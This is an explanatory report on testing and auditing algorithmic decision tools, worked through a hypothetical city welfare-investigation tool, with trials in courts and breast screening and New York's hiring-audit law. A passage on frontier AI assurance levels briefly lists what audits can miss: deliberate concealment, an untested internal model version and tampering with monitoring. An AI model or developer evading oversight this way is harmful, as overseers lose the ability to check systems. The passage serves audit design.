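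In practice the city would have to rely on a sample. The 4,000 random applications it needs for its accuracy test would include about 800 from group B, 60 of them with a serious error. If the tool found 40 of those 60, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in group B would run from about 54% to 77%. The city could estimate false-positive rates more precisely, because most applications are sound. The interval for the gap in those rates between the groups would run from about 8 to 14 percentage points.

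Intersecting groups are much harder to assess. If 5% of group B are disabled women, the sample would contain 40 of them and perhaps three serious errors, too few to estimate sensitivity usefully. If the tool wrongly flagged seven of the other 37, their actual false-positive rate could be from about 9% to 34%. The city could combine several years of data, provided the rules and the tool had not changed. It could also draw more applications from small groups and weight the results accordingly, but this would subject more of their sound applicants to a check. For the smallest groups, the city may learn more by reading every file and interviewing the people concerned than by calculating error rates.

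A test may find no significant difference between groups because its sample is too small, even if a real difference exists. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 60% to 50%, the city would need about 390 serious errors in each group, and group B produces only 150 a year. A small test would usually miss such a gap, so suppliers would benefit from testing too little. The city can avoid this by setting the largest acceptable gap, say five percentage points, and passing the tool only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. If a group is too small for this, the test report should describe the result as unknown.

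### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Models with the same accuracy can distribute their mistakes differently, so a gap between groups may be avoidable. Under the US hiring guidelines, an employer choosing between two substantially equally valid procedures should use the one with less adverse impact, and a validity study should include a search for alternatives.

For the welfare tool, the city would first state how much performance it would give up. It might accept any version that finds at least 295 serious errors in 1,250 investigations, compared with the present 300. The supplier would then train many versions with different input fields, labels, settings and random starting points, discard those that miss the minimum, and rank the rest by the gap in false-positive rates between groups. A good first step is often to remove a field that contributes little to accuracy but differs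 sharply between groups. The supplier needs group data to compare the versions, but the finished tool need not use them.

The version chosen by such a search will usually look better than it is. Suppose 40 versions all have a true gap of 11 points, and the supplier tests each on a separate sample of 4,000 applications. By luck, the best would appear to have a gap of about 8 points. Testing all the versions on the same files reduces this effect but does not remove it, so the city should measure the chosen version again on files not used in the search. It should also ask how many versions the supplier tried, since a search that stopped after three shows little about what was possible.

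The legal status of these searches in the United States is now in dispute. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, a worker who challenges a selection procedure must prove that an alternative would be equally effective, taking cost into account, and an employer need not adopt an alternative whose cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to finish withdrawing the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027.

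Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the law sensibly judges any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires, and that it protects qualified workers of all backgrounds. The two sides differ most over motive. The Justice Department regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance, which could cover choosing a model because it narrows a racial gap. But the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims. An American employer could therefore face a claim whether it adopts the less discriminatory model or ignores it, though on different grounds.

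## Value: does using the system improve on current practice

A system can be lawful, accurate, reliable and fair and still not be worth using. Its value is the change in outcomes, costs and burdens compared with what would happen without the system. Testers cannot measure this from the system's output alone, because it depends on how staff use the output and what they would have done without it.

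Whether the system improves on current practice also depends on whose gains and losses count. The welfare tool saves no investigation time, so its benefits are the 50 extra errors it finds and the 50 people it spares a needless investigation. Finding an overpayment benefits the city, while finding an underpayment benefits the household and increases what the city pays. If the 50 extra errors were all overpayments averaging €1,000, the city would recover €50,000 a year, and a licence costing €60,000 would leave it worse off even though applicants had gained. Burdens can also shift between groups. The tool wrongly flags 600 people in group A and 350 in group B. If caseworkers had needlessly investigated 700 and 300, the total would fall by 50, but 50 more people in group B would face a needless investigation.

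Current practice is usually a mix of rules, priority categories and discretion, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, but the city should also compare the tool with other ways of spending the money. If a confusing question about irregular earnings causes 150 of the 500 errors, and a clearer one would prevent half of those, the city could prevent 75 errors by rewriting the form, without investigating anyone.

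### Net benefit

To compare the tool with the caseworkers in a single figure, the council has to decide how many needless investigations it would accept to find one error. Medical statisticians make this kind of comparison with a measure called net benefit. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains it with the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He in effect considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. At a risk of exactly 20% he is indifferent, so a 20% chance of the benefit must balance an 80% chance of the harm, which makes the harm a quarter of the size of the benefit. For any threshold probability p, the same reasoning gives a weight of p/(1 − p), the odds at the threshold:

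net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of people assessed. If the city would investigate nine sound files to find one error, its threshold is 10% and the weight is 1/9. The tool's net benefit is 0.0300 − 0.0950/9, or 0.0194, and the caseworkers' is 0.0250 − 0.1000/9, or 0.0139. Over 10,000 applications, the difference is worth about as much as finding 56 extra errors a year with no added false alarms. The tool finds 50 more errors than the caseworkers do, and it also spares 50 people a needless investigation, which is worth about as much as finding another six errors.

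The next table shows how net benefit changes as the city gives more weight to avoiding needless investigations. Investigating nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

| Sound files the city would investigate to find one error | Weight | Tool | Caseworkers | Investigate everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1/19 | 0.0250 | 0.0197 | 0 |
| 9 | 1/9 | 0.0194 | 0.0139 | −0.0556 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.0063 | 0 | −0.1875 |
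| 3 | 1/3 | −0.0017 | −0.0083 | −0.2667 |

The tool beats the caseworkers in every row because it finds more errors and burdens fewer people. In the last row, though, the city would do better to investigate nobody. A supplier who compared the tool only with the caseworkers would miss this.

The weight given to needless investigations can also change which of two cut-offs is better. Suppose lowering the cut-off raises the number of flags from 1,250 to 1,500, which finds 20 more errors but causes 230 more needless investigations. At a weight of 1/9, those investigations offset about 26 found errors, so the lower cut-off is worse. At a weight of 1/19, they offset only about 12, so the lower cut-off is better.

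A council that counted only money would set the weight at 1/4, since an investigation that costs €200 breaks even at a 20% chance of finding a €1,000 error. At that weight the caseworkers' investigations only break even. A council that chooses 1/9 must value finding errors for more than the money, perhaps because some households are getting less than they are due. If it also counted the anxiety and delayed payments that investigations cause applicants, it would have a reason to set the weight above 1/4.

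People can reasonably disagree about the weight, so *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests plotting net benefit against preference and looking for the option that does best across a range of preferences. The council should set that range before it sees the results. Net benefit still treats all errors as equally important and does not account for which group bears the false alarms. When applied to the tool's flags, it also assumes that caseworkers investigate every flagged file and find every error in it.

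### Why a better prediction may change nothing

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a prediction can improve outcomes only by changing decisions, so evaluators should measure separately how the prediction affects decisions and how those decisions affect outcomes. A rain forecast is useful because umbrellas are known to work, but many public services have no similarly dependable response to a prediction.

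Wisconsin's public schools use a system that predicts which students will fail to finish high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated it in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using records of more than 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021. The predictions sorted students well by risk, as nearly 97% of those rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those rated high-risk. To find out whether the high-risk label helped, the researchers compared students just above and just below the cut-off, who should be almost alike in other respects. The label may have raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so it may have had no benefit. The result was similarly uncertain among schools that actively used the system.

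Earlier trials of such warnings also found little benefit. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students, and randomly assigned about half of the schools to adopt a warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but suspensions and low grades had not. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. The Wisconsin data matter because these trials were too short to measure graduation.

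The Wisconsin result may have occurred because schools had too little guidance and money to act on a warning. Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual scores. Once a model had information about schools and districts, adding each student's test scores, absences and disciplinary record improved its predictions only slightly. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. They show that choosing students by school and district would reach a group at least as suitable for help as individual scores would, provided that the help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. They caution against applying this finding to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

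Even when an effective response exists, the people at highest risk may not be the ones it helps most. Suppose a city has one place in supported housing. Without it, Ana has a 90% chance of becoming homeless again and Ben a 50% chance. With it, the chances fall to 85% for Ana and 20% for Ben. Ranking by risk gives the place to Ana and reduces the expected number of people returning to homelessness by 0.05, while ranking by benefit gives it to Ben and reduces the number by 0.30. Helping the worst-off is also a legitimate aim, and Raji and colleagues do not say that benefit should always take priority. They want organisations to choose between these aims openly instead of adopting whichever one is built into an existing tool. The small benefit to Ana may also be a reason to design more intensive help.

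### Capacity and scarcity

Accurate predictions also achieve little without enough capacity to act on them. Moon, Tamura and colleagues point out in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) that predictions do not necessarily lead to services when foster homes and housing are scarce. Raji and colleagues cite recent research in which expanding access to a service did more for welfare than improving the predictions used to ration it.

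Caseworkers now find errors in 20% of the files they investigate, so finding 50 more errors without the tool would take 250 more investigations. These would cost the city €50,000 and burden 200 more people whose applications were sound. The extra files would probably be less suspicious than those the caseworkers already choose, so the real cost would be higher. The tool is therefore a better purchase than more investigations if it costs well under €50,000 a year and performs as it did in the test. The answer might be different for a service that people want, such as debt advice, because offering it to another 250 people would help some of them and harm few.

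Scarcity also affects fairness. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) examines what happens when an agency ranks people by category and serves the highest category first. Suppose 500 families and 500 single adults apply for housing. The top category contains 90 families and 10 single adults, and the second contains 180 families and 120 single adults. With 400 places, 54% of families and 26% of single adults get housing. With 100 places, the figures are 18% and 2%. The gap narrows from 28 percentage points to 16, but families go from being about twice as likely as single adults to get a place to nine times as likely.

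Moon and Guha show that this ratio can grow without limit as resources shrink, even if the agency treats everyone within a category equally. If the agency instead gives each category a fixed share of the places, a cut reduces everyone's chances in the same proportion, as long as no category has more places than people. But some places then go to people in less need while some people in the top category go without. The same arithmetic applies to burdens, so the city should check the welfare tool's flag rates for each group at the number of investigations it can carry out.

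### What randomised trials found in courts and clinics

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses an arrested person's age and criminal history to produce scores that American courts use to predict whether the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, so that court officials saw the PSA's scores and its recommendation in only half of them. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials' decisions moved modestly towards the PSA's recommendations when they saw them. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, officials released 45% without requiring money when they saw the score and 58% when they did not.

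These changes had no detectable effect on outcomes. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, and the trial found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the score may have separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, and that bail may have deterred few people. They estimate that the bail decision affected the behavior of only about 5% of arrested people. If so, even a perfect score could not have prevented much misconduct by improving those decisions.

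*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses interim data from 1,891 of the cases to compare the officials alone, the officials with the PSA, and the PSA alone. Officials who had not seen the PSA's recommendation decided differently from it in about 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly reduce the officials' mistakes. The PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the officials did.

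The preferred system again depended on how much weight a false positive was given. A false positive here means setting bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. For missed court dates, the data favoured the officials over the PSA alone if a false positive was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a false negative. For new violent crime, the data favoured the officials at ratios as low as 0.35. The data did not clearly favour the PSA alone at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. This is strong evidence against replacing the officials with the PSA in Dane County, but it covers only one county and one fairly simple score.

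The result in breast screening was much better. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or AI-supported screening. The software sorted scans by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped radiologists detect cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the detection and workload figures.

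| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than current practice, because saving radiologists' time is valuable in itself. The limit was set at a 20% higher rate of cancers found between screenings. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The whole interval is within the limit, but it also includes higher rates, so the trial does not show that AI reduces these cancers. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of tumours that would never have caused harm.

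The difference from Dane County probably has more to do with what follows the prediction than with how sophisticated the software is. A radiologist who sees a suspicious scan can call the woman back for further tests, and effective treatments exist if she has cancer. The Swedish researchers also tested a complete procedure, including how to decide which scans needed a second reader.

### Testing people and software together

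The human override that the AI Act requires improves decisions only if the person is right more often than the system when they disagree. Suppose caseworkers dismiss 250 of the welfare tool's 1,250 flags and investigate 250 unflagged files of their choice instead. If the dismissed files contain 20 errors and the replacements contain 50, the number of errors found rises from the tool's 300 to 330. If the dismissed files contain 90 errors and the replacements contain 30, it falls to 240, which is less than the caseworkers found without the tool.

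Staff can accept the system's output when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (wrongful override). Sánchez describes evidence of over-reliance in medicine. In one experiment, people read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were incorrect. In another, wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. These were single studies, so the size of the effect in ordinary practice is uncertain.

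Judges seem to have the opposite tendency. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, found that judges often overrode the scores and showed little sign of over-relying on them. In one study of sentencing in Virginia, the recommendations influenced judges less over time. In a randomised pilot described in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, employment caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers. Too many alerts can also lead users to ignore a system, which is a particular danger for one that alerts as often as the first Epic sepsis model.

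A rule against all overrides would prevent good ones as well as bad ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which a minority did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances that the algorithm did not take into account. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of misconduct.

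A system that performs well on its own may still not help its users. In a trial described by Sánchez, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Moon and colleagues tried language models on case notes at a Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help track a family's progress towards agreed goals, but they missed developments that required a social worker's judgement, which were what staff most wanted help with.

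The city can test for both kinds of failure before launch. It can give caseworkers files whose true status it knows, attach correct flags to some and wrong flags to others, and count how many wrong flags the caseworkers accept and how many correct ones they dismiss. During a pilot, someone other than the caseworker should investigate a random sample of the dismissed flags, because otherwise nobody will find out which dismissals were wrong.

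The results may depend on how the city arranges the review. Caseworkers could record their own view of a file before seeing the flag, which resembles the pattern Sánchez calls calibrated reliance. They also need information that the tool lacks, such as a conversation with the applicant, and time to use that information. Raji and colleagues suggest that when people and models have different information, the model should handle routine cases and pass ambiguous ones to people. For the welfare tool, the law may limit how much the city can automate this way.

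Oversight also requires skills that people may lose. In one colonoscopy study reported by Sánchez, after doctors began using AI routinely, their detection rate for precancerous growths when working without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something else may have caused the fall. The city could keep a random share of applications free of flags, which would give caseworkers practice and keep the comparator up to date.

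### Silent running, staged introduction and randomised pilots

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi liken the evaluation of a decision aid to the phases of a drug trial. Researchers first check whether the aid predicts well, then compare it with human judgement, and finally measure what happens when people use it. The city can take the last two steps before adopting the aid everywhere.

| Design | Procedure | Main use | Main weakness |
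|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The tool assesses live applications, but caseworkers do not see the flags | Comparing the tool's choices with the caseworkers' | Does not show how caseworkers respond to a flag |
| Staged introduction | Offices start using the tool on different dates, in random order | Measuring the effect of the whole procedure, including training | A few offices give imprecise results |
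| Randomised pilot | Chance decides, for each application, whether the caseworker sees the tool's output | Measuring how the tool changes decisions and outcomes | Needs many cases, and caseworkers may carry habits from one group to the other |

Silent running gives precise results because both methods choose from the same files. Suppose, as in the earlier example, the tool and the caseworkers each choose 1,250 files in a year and agree on 600. The city investigates those 600, the 650 that only the caseworkers chose and the 650 that only the tool chose, without telling the investigators which method chose each file. It finds 50 errors in the caseworkers' 650 files and 100 in the tool's. The tool therefore finds 50 more errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26 to 74. The comparison requires 650 extra investigations, of which 550 involve people whose applications are sound.

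A randomised pilot needs no extra investigations but gives a less precise answer. If the city randomly splits a year's applications in half and caseworkers follow the tool in one half, it should expect to find about 150 errors with the tool and 125 without it. Scaled to a full year's applications, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from 14 fewer errors found to 114 more. To have an 80% chance of detecting the tool's advantage, the city would need about 33,500 applications, which would take more than three years to collect. Several cities running the pilot together could reach that number sooner.

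Random assignment also partly solves the problem of missing labels. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that evaluators can use it to measure the difference between two methods' mistakes even when they can't measure the mistakes of either one. If cases are randomly split into two large halves, each half contains about the same number of errors, so if caseworkers find 25 more with the tool, they must miss about 25 fewer. The method requires that the tool's output affect outcomes only through the caseworker's decision. If caseworkers told applicants that a computer had flagged them, some might withdraw valid claims, and the comparison would be unsound.

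If offices adopt the system in stages, their order should be random, because managers might otherwise begin with the best-run offices. Sánchez cites a trial of this kind in acute stroke care, where staff would find it hard to switch between two procedures from one patient to the next. Comparing results before and after a single launch date is weaker still, since a new benefit rule in the same month could explain any change.

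The city would do best to run the tool silently first and stop if its choices are no better than the caseworkers' own. If they are better, a randomised pilot can show whether caseworkers act on the flags and what happens to applicants.

### The case against predicting individuals

Angelina Wang and her colleagues, whose work *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites, question the legitimacy of "predictive optimization", the practice of predicting individuals' futures and making important decisions about them on that basis. Their objections include the use of stand-in outcomes, the gap between predicting something and changing it, and the difficulty of contesting a forecast. They think these problems affect the whole class of systems and that better engineering of a particular product would not remove them. The Wisconsin study raises the practical objection that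 scoring individual students can divert attention and money from the schools where most of the problems are.

One reply is that officials also make predictions, often badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The study's simulation suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. These figures assume that judges would follow the algorithm, but the Dane County trial shows that little may change when judges only receive advice.

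Another reply is that predictions can work when they lead to substantial help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. The trial tested the predictions and the advising together, so the advising might have worked just as well with a simpler way of choosing students.

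The objection about forecasting someone's future has less force against the welfare tool, because any error is already in the application and a caseworker can look for it. In this respect the tool is more like breast screening than crime prediction. But an investigation is a burden that applicants can't decline the way a student can decline extra advice. The city should therefore have to show that the tool does better than both the caseworkers and a clearer form, and applicants should not have to prove that it does harm.

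## Audit frameworks: who examines the system and how an opinion is formed

An auditor can test only what the supplier and the city are willing to show. Access therefore limits what any audit of the welfare tool could conclude, whoever carries it out.

### Seven levels of access

People often describe access to a model as either "black-box", where an auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs, or "white-box", where the auditor can see everything. Koshiyama and colleagues divide this range into seven levels, each including the ones before it.

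| Level | What the auditor gets | Tests this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process | Documents and checklists, but no use of the model | Checking whether the developer followed its own procedures |
| 2. Model | The ability to submit invented inputs | Trying to fool the model, and finding which inputs affect the result |
| 3. Inputs | The data used to train and check the model, without outcomes | Comparing selection rates between groups |
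| 4. Outcomes | The recorded outcome for each case | Measuring error rates by group, and looking for drift |
| 5. Parameters | The ability to adjust the model's internal settings | Measuring how stable the results and explanations are |
| 6. Learning goal | The objective that the developer trained the model to meet | Retraining the model, and measuring what less bias would cost in performance |
| 7. Full disclosure | Everything, including the model's type and design | Questioning the choice of model |

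At level 2, an auditor of the welfare tool could check whether the reason given for a flag is the real one. Sensitivity, precision and the false-positive rate can't be calculated without outcomes, so an auditor below level 4 cannot check whether the tool meets the city's accuracy threshold. Even at level 4, the auditor would need results from a random sample, because the outcomes are unknown for files that nobody investigated.

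Higher levels of access allow more accurate and detailed reports but expose more of the supplier's secrets. Koshiyama and colleagues think full disclosure suits internal auditors and consultants bound by confidentiality agreements, and that checklists may be enough for low-risk systems. They observe that a law can set the minimum level. In their view, the EU's Digital Services Act requires only level 1 for its audits of large online platforms, while New York City's law on hiring tools requires level 4. The New York rating seems too high, because that law asks for selection rates, which an auditor can calculate at level 3.

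The scale covers the model but not the people who use it. An auditor with all of the welfare tool's code could not tell whether caseworkers freeze payments as soon as they see a flag. The city would have to open its files and let the auditor interview staff to find out.

### Internal audits and a list of 56 criteria

Published frameworks differ in what they examine, who does the work and what the work produces.

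| Framework | What it examines | Who does the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | A product during its development | The developer's own staff | A report and a plan for reducing risks |
| System accountability benchmark | Data, model, code and the system in use | Any auditor | A card with 56 ratings |
| Criterion audit | Compliance with a law or standard | An independent auditor | A public opinion and a certificate |
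| AI Assurance Levels | An AI company and its systems | Independent auditors | An opinion with a stated level of confidence |

The best-known framework for internal audits comes from *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of whom then worked at Google. The auditors first define the product's intended use and possible harms, then map who builds it and who it affects. They collect documents such as datasheets and model cards, test the product, and finally decide with the developers which risks need fixing before release.

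Internal auditors have full access while the system is still easy to change. At the welfare tool's supplier, they might notice that the bank-balance field reveals the outcome and remove it before anyone trains a model on it. But they work for the company that wants to sell the tool, and outsiders may never see their report.

*System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) presents a checklist of 56 criteria covering the whole life of a system. The criteria form a grid with rows for data, model, code and system, and columns for development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. In the data row, for example, the auditor looks for a data dictionary, accurate labels, anonymisation and a data protection impact assessment. The auditor rates each criterion, and the ratings appear on a circular chart as arcs coloured from red to green.

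The list is a good reminder of what to look for but a poor basis for a decision. Only one of the 56 criteria directly concerns the system's accuracy, so a welfare tool that selected applications no better than chance could still be rated green on the other 55. Gursoy and Kakadiaris also leave the standard for each rating to future work. They asked experts in law, policy and technology whether the list was complete and every item essential, but this does not establish that two auditors would give the same system the same ratings.

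### The criterion audit, step by step

Lam and colleagues model their "criterion audit" on the auditing of company accounts. An independent auditor checks a system against public criteria derived from a law or standard, each precise enough for the auditor to say whether the system meets it. The audit has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** The auditor uses interviews or a questionnaire to establish what the system consists of. For the welfare tool, this would include the model's version, the cut-off that produces 1,250 flags and the instructions to caseworkers.
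2. **Documents.** The organisation submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor can ask for more, and then forms a preliminary opinion.
3. **Verification.** The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading official messages or watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. **Report.** The auditor publishes the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The organisation may see the report first, but only to point out factual errors and important omissions.
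5. **Certificate.** The system receives a certificate that records the outcome.

Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for audits under New York's hiring law. Eight concern the statistics on race and sex that the law requires. They added three on governance and three on risk assessment, because statistics can mislead an auditor who doesn't know how people use the tool. In their example, recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. An auditor who learned this from the risk assessment would check whether the statistics accounted for page position.

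The auditor has to judge whether the evidence is appropriate, sufficient and free of material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to change a reader's decision. Suppose the welfare tool's supplier reports that the tool caught 120 of 200 serious errors in a test, which passes the city's threshold. The auditor rereads the files and finds that ten of the 120 contained no serious error. The corrected result is 110 of 190, or 57.9%, which still passes, so the mistake is not material. If 20 of the 120 had been wrongly labelled, the result would be 100 of 180, or 55.6%, and the tool would fail, because a sample of that size needs a result above about 57.3%.

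Auditors of company accounts can give one of four opinions: the accounts are sound, sound apart from stated problems, unsound, or there is too little evidence to say. Lam and colleagues regret that AI auditing has no widely adopted equivalent. The fourth opinion would be particularly useful to the city. If the supplier refused to hand over its test files, an auditor who could certify only "pass" or "fail" would have to guess.

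### Testing the system or checking the supplier's tests

An auditor can run the tests or check tests that the developer has already run. Lam and colleagues prefer checking the developer's tests. This is cheaper when a company has dozens or hundreds of algorithms, and they argue that auditors who run their own tests are too close to them to judge them impartially. They concede that direct testing gives better protection against rubber-stamping.

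Their argument about distance is sound, but the supplier has a much stronger interest in a good result than the auditor. A supplier that runs the tests also chooses the data, the groups and the number of attempts, and an auditor who sees only the final report may not learn about the options the supplier rejected. The errors in the civil war studies, for example, were discovered only when Kapoor and Narayanan examined the code and data.

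The city can combine the two approaches. The auditor could rely on the supplier's records for matters such as staff training and security procedures, after checking a sample of them. To get the few figures the city will use to decide whether to buy the tool, the auditor should run it on applications the supplier has never seen.

### Assurance levels for frontier AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits for companies that build general-purpose models no more than a year behind the most capable ones. They define four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

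| Level | Typical length and cost | Access | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, test logs, records of decisions and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
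| 3. High | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, training data and staff | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Audits at the first two levels can detect mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote in January 2026, only level 1 was in use, and the technology for the two highest levels did not yet exist.

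Auditors examine the company as well as its models to avoid "abstraction errors", in which an auditor studies one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a model may pass every test while the company uses a different version internally without the same safeguards. At level 2, the auditor therefore confirms that the audited model is the one in use. The auditor also lists the assumptions behind each opinion, and the opinion lapses when one of them stops being true.

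These last two ideas would work for the welfare tool, but the audits would be too expensive. The 50 extra errors the tool finds are worth at most about €50,000 a year to the city, so even the cheapest of these audits would cost more than several years of that benefit. A narrower audit of a simple tool should cost much less, and several cities could share it, although each would still need to check its own applications and procedures.

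### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

A public audit office does not need an invitation or a fee from the organisation it examines. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) mentions the Netherlands as a country where a public body can audit algorithms for legal compliance. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the central government spends money, published its examination of nine algorithms that government organisations were already using.

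Its criteria covered governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and general computer controls, such as limits on who can log in and change the software. All four areas included ethical questions. Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six did not, which exposed the government to risks such as bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and poor control over the algorithm's performance. The police, for instance, did not check for bias in a system that predicted where and when incidents were likely.

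The court did not choose the nine algorithms at random, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms are deficient. A missing control also does not prove harm, since a system nobody has checked for bias may be fair. But these requirements were basic, and an organisation could have met most of them before switching the algorithm on.

### New York City's Local Law 144

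New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, the law has barred employers in the city from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit must report how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. It also gives each group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, as in the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result far below that rule's 0.8 threshold and keep using the tool.

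The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, report that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

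### How many employers complied

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have had no such tool, some may have decided that theirs was exempt, and others may have posted the report where the students could not find it. The 18 that published an audit could be anything from under 5% of the employers covered by the law to all of them, depending on how many of the 391 used tools it covered. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

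The best evidence on the audits themselves comes from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), which collected every report the team could find up to early November 2024. The 44 reports came from 31 organisations and covered 116 audits. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies by revenue had published a report.

The two studies' findings can both be true because one counts ratios and the other counts audits, which each contain many ratios. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. If an audit had 18 ratios and each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, at least one would do so about half the time. Employers with poor results have a reason not to publish, since a low ratio could help someone sue them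 under federal law. The published audits may therefore look better than the unpublished ones.

### What was wrong with the audits

Missing data was the most widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9, and also assesses 40 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would fall to 45 of 140, or 32%, and the ratio to 0.64. If the tool selected all 40 women, the ratio would be 1.21.

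Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits that gave enough information and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

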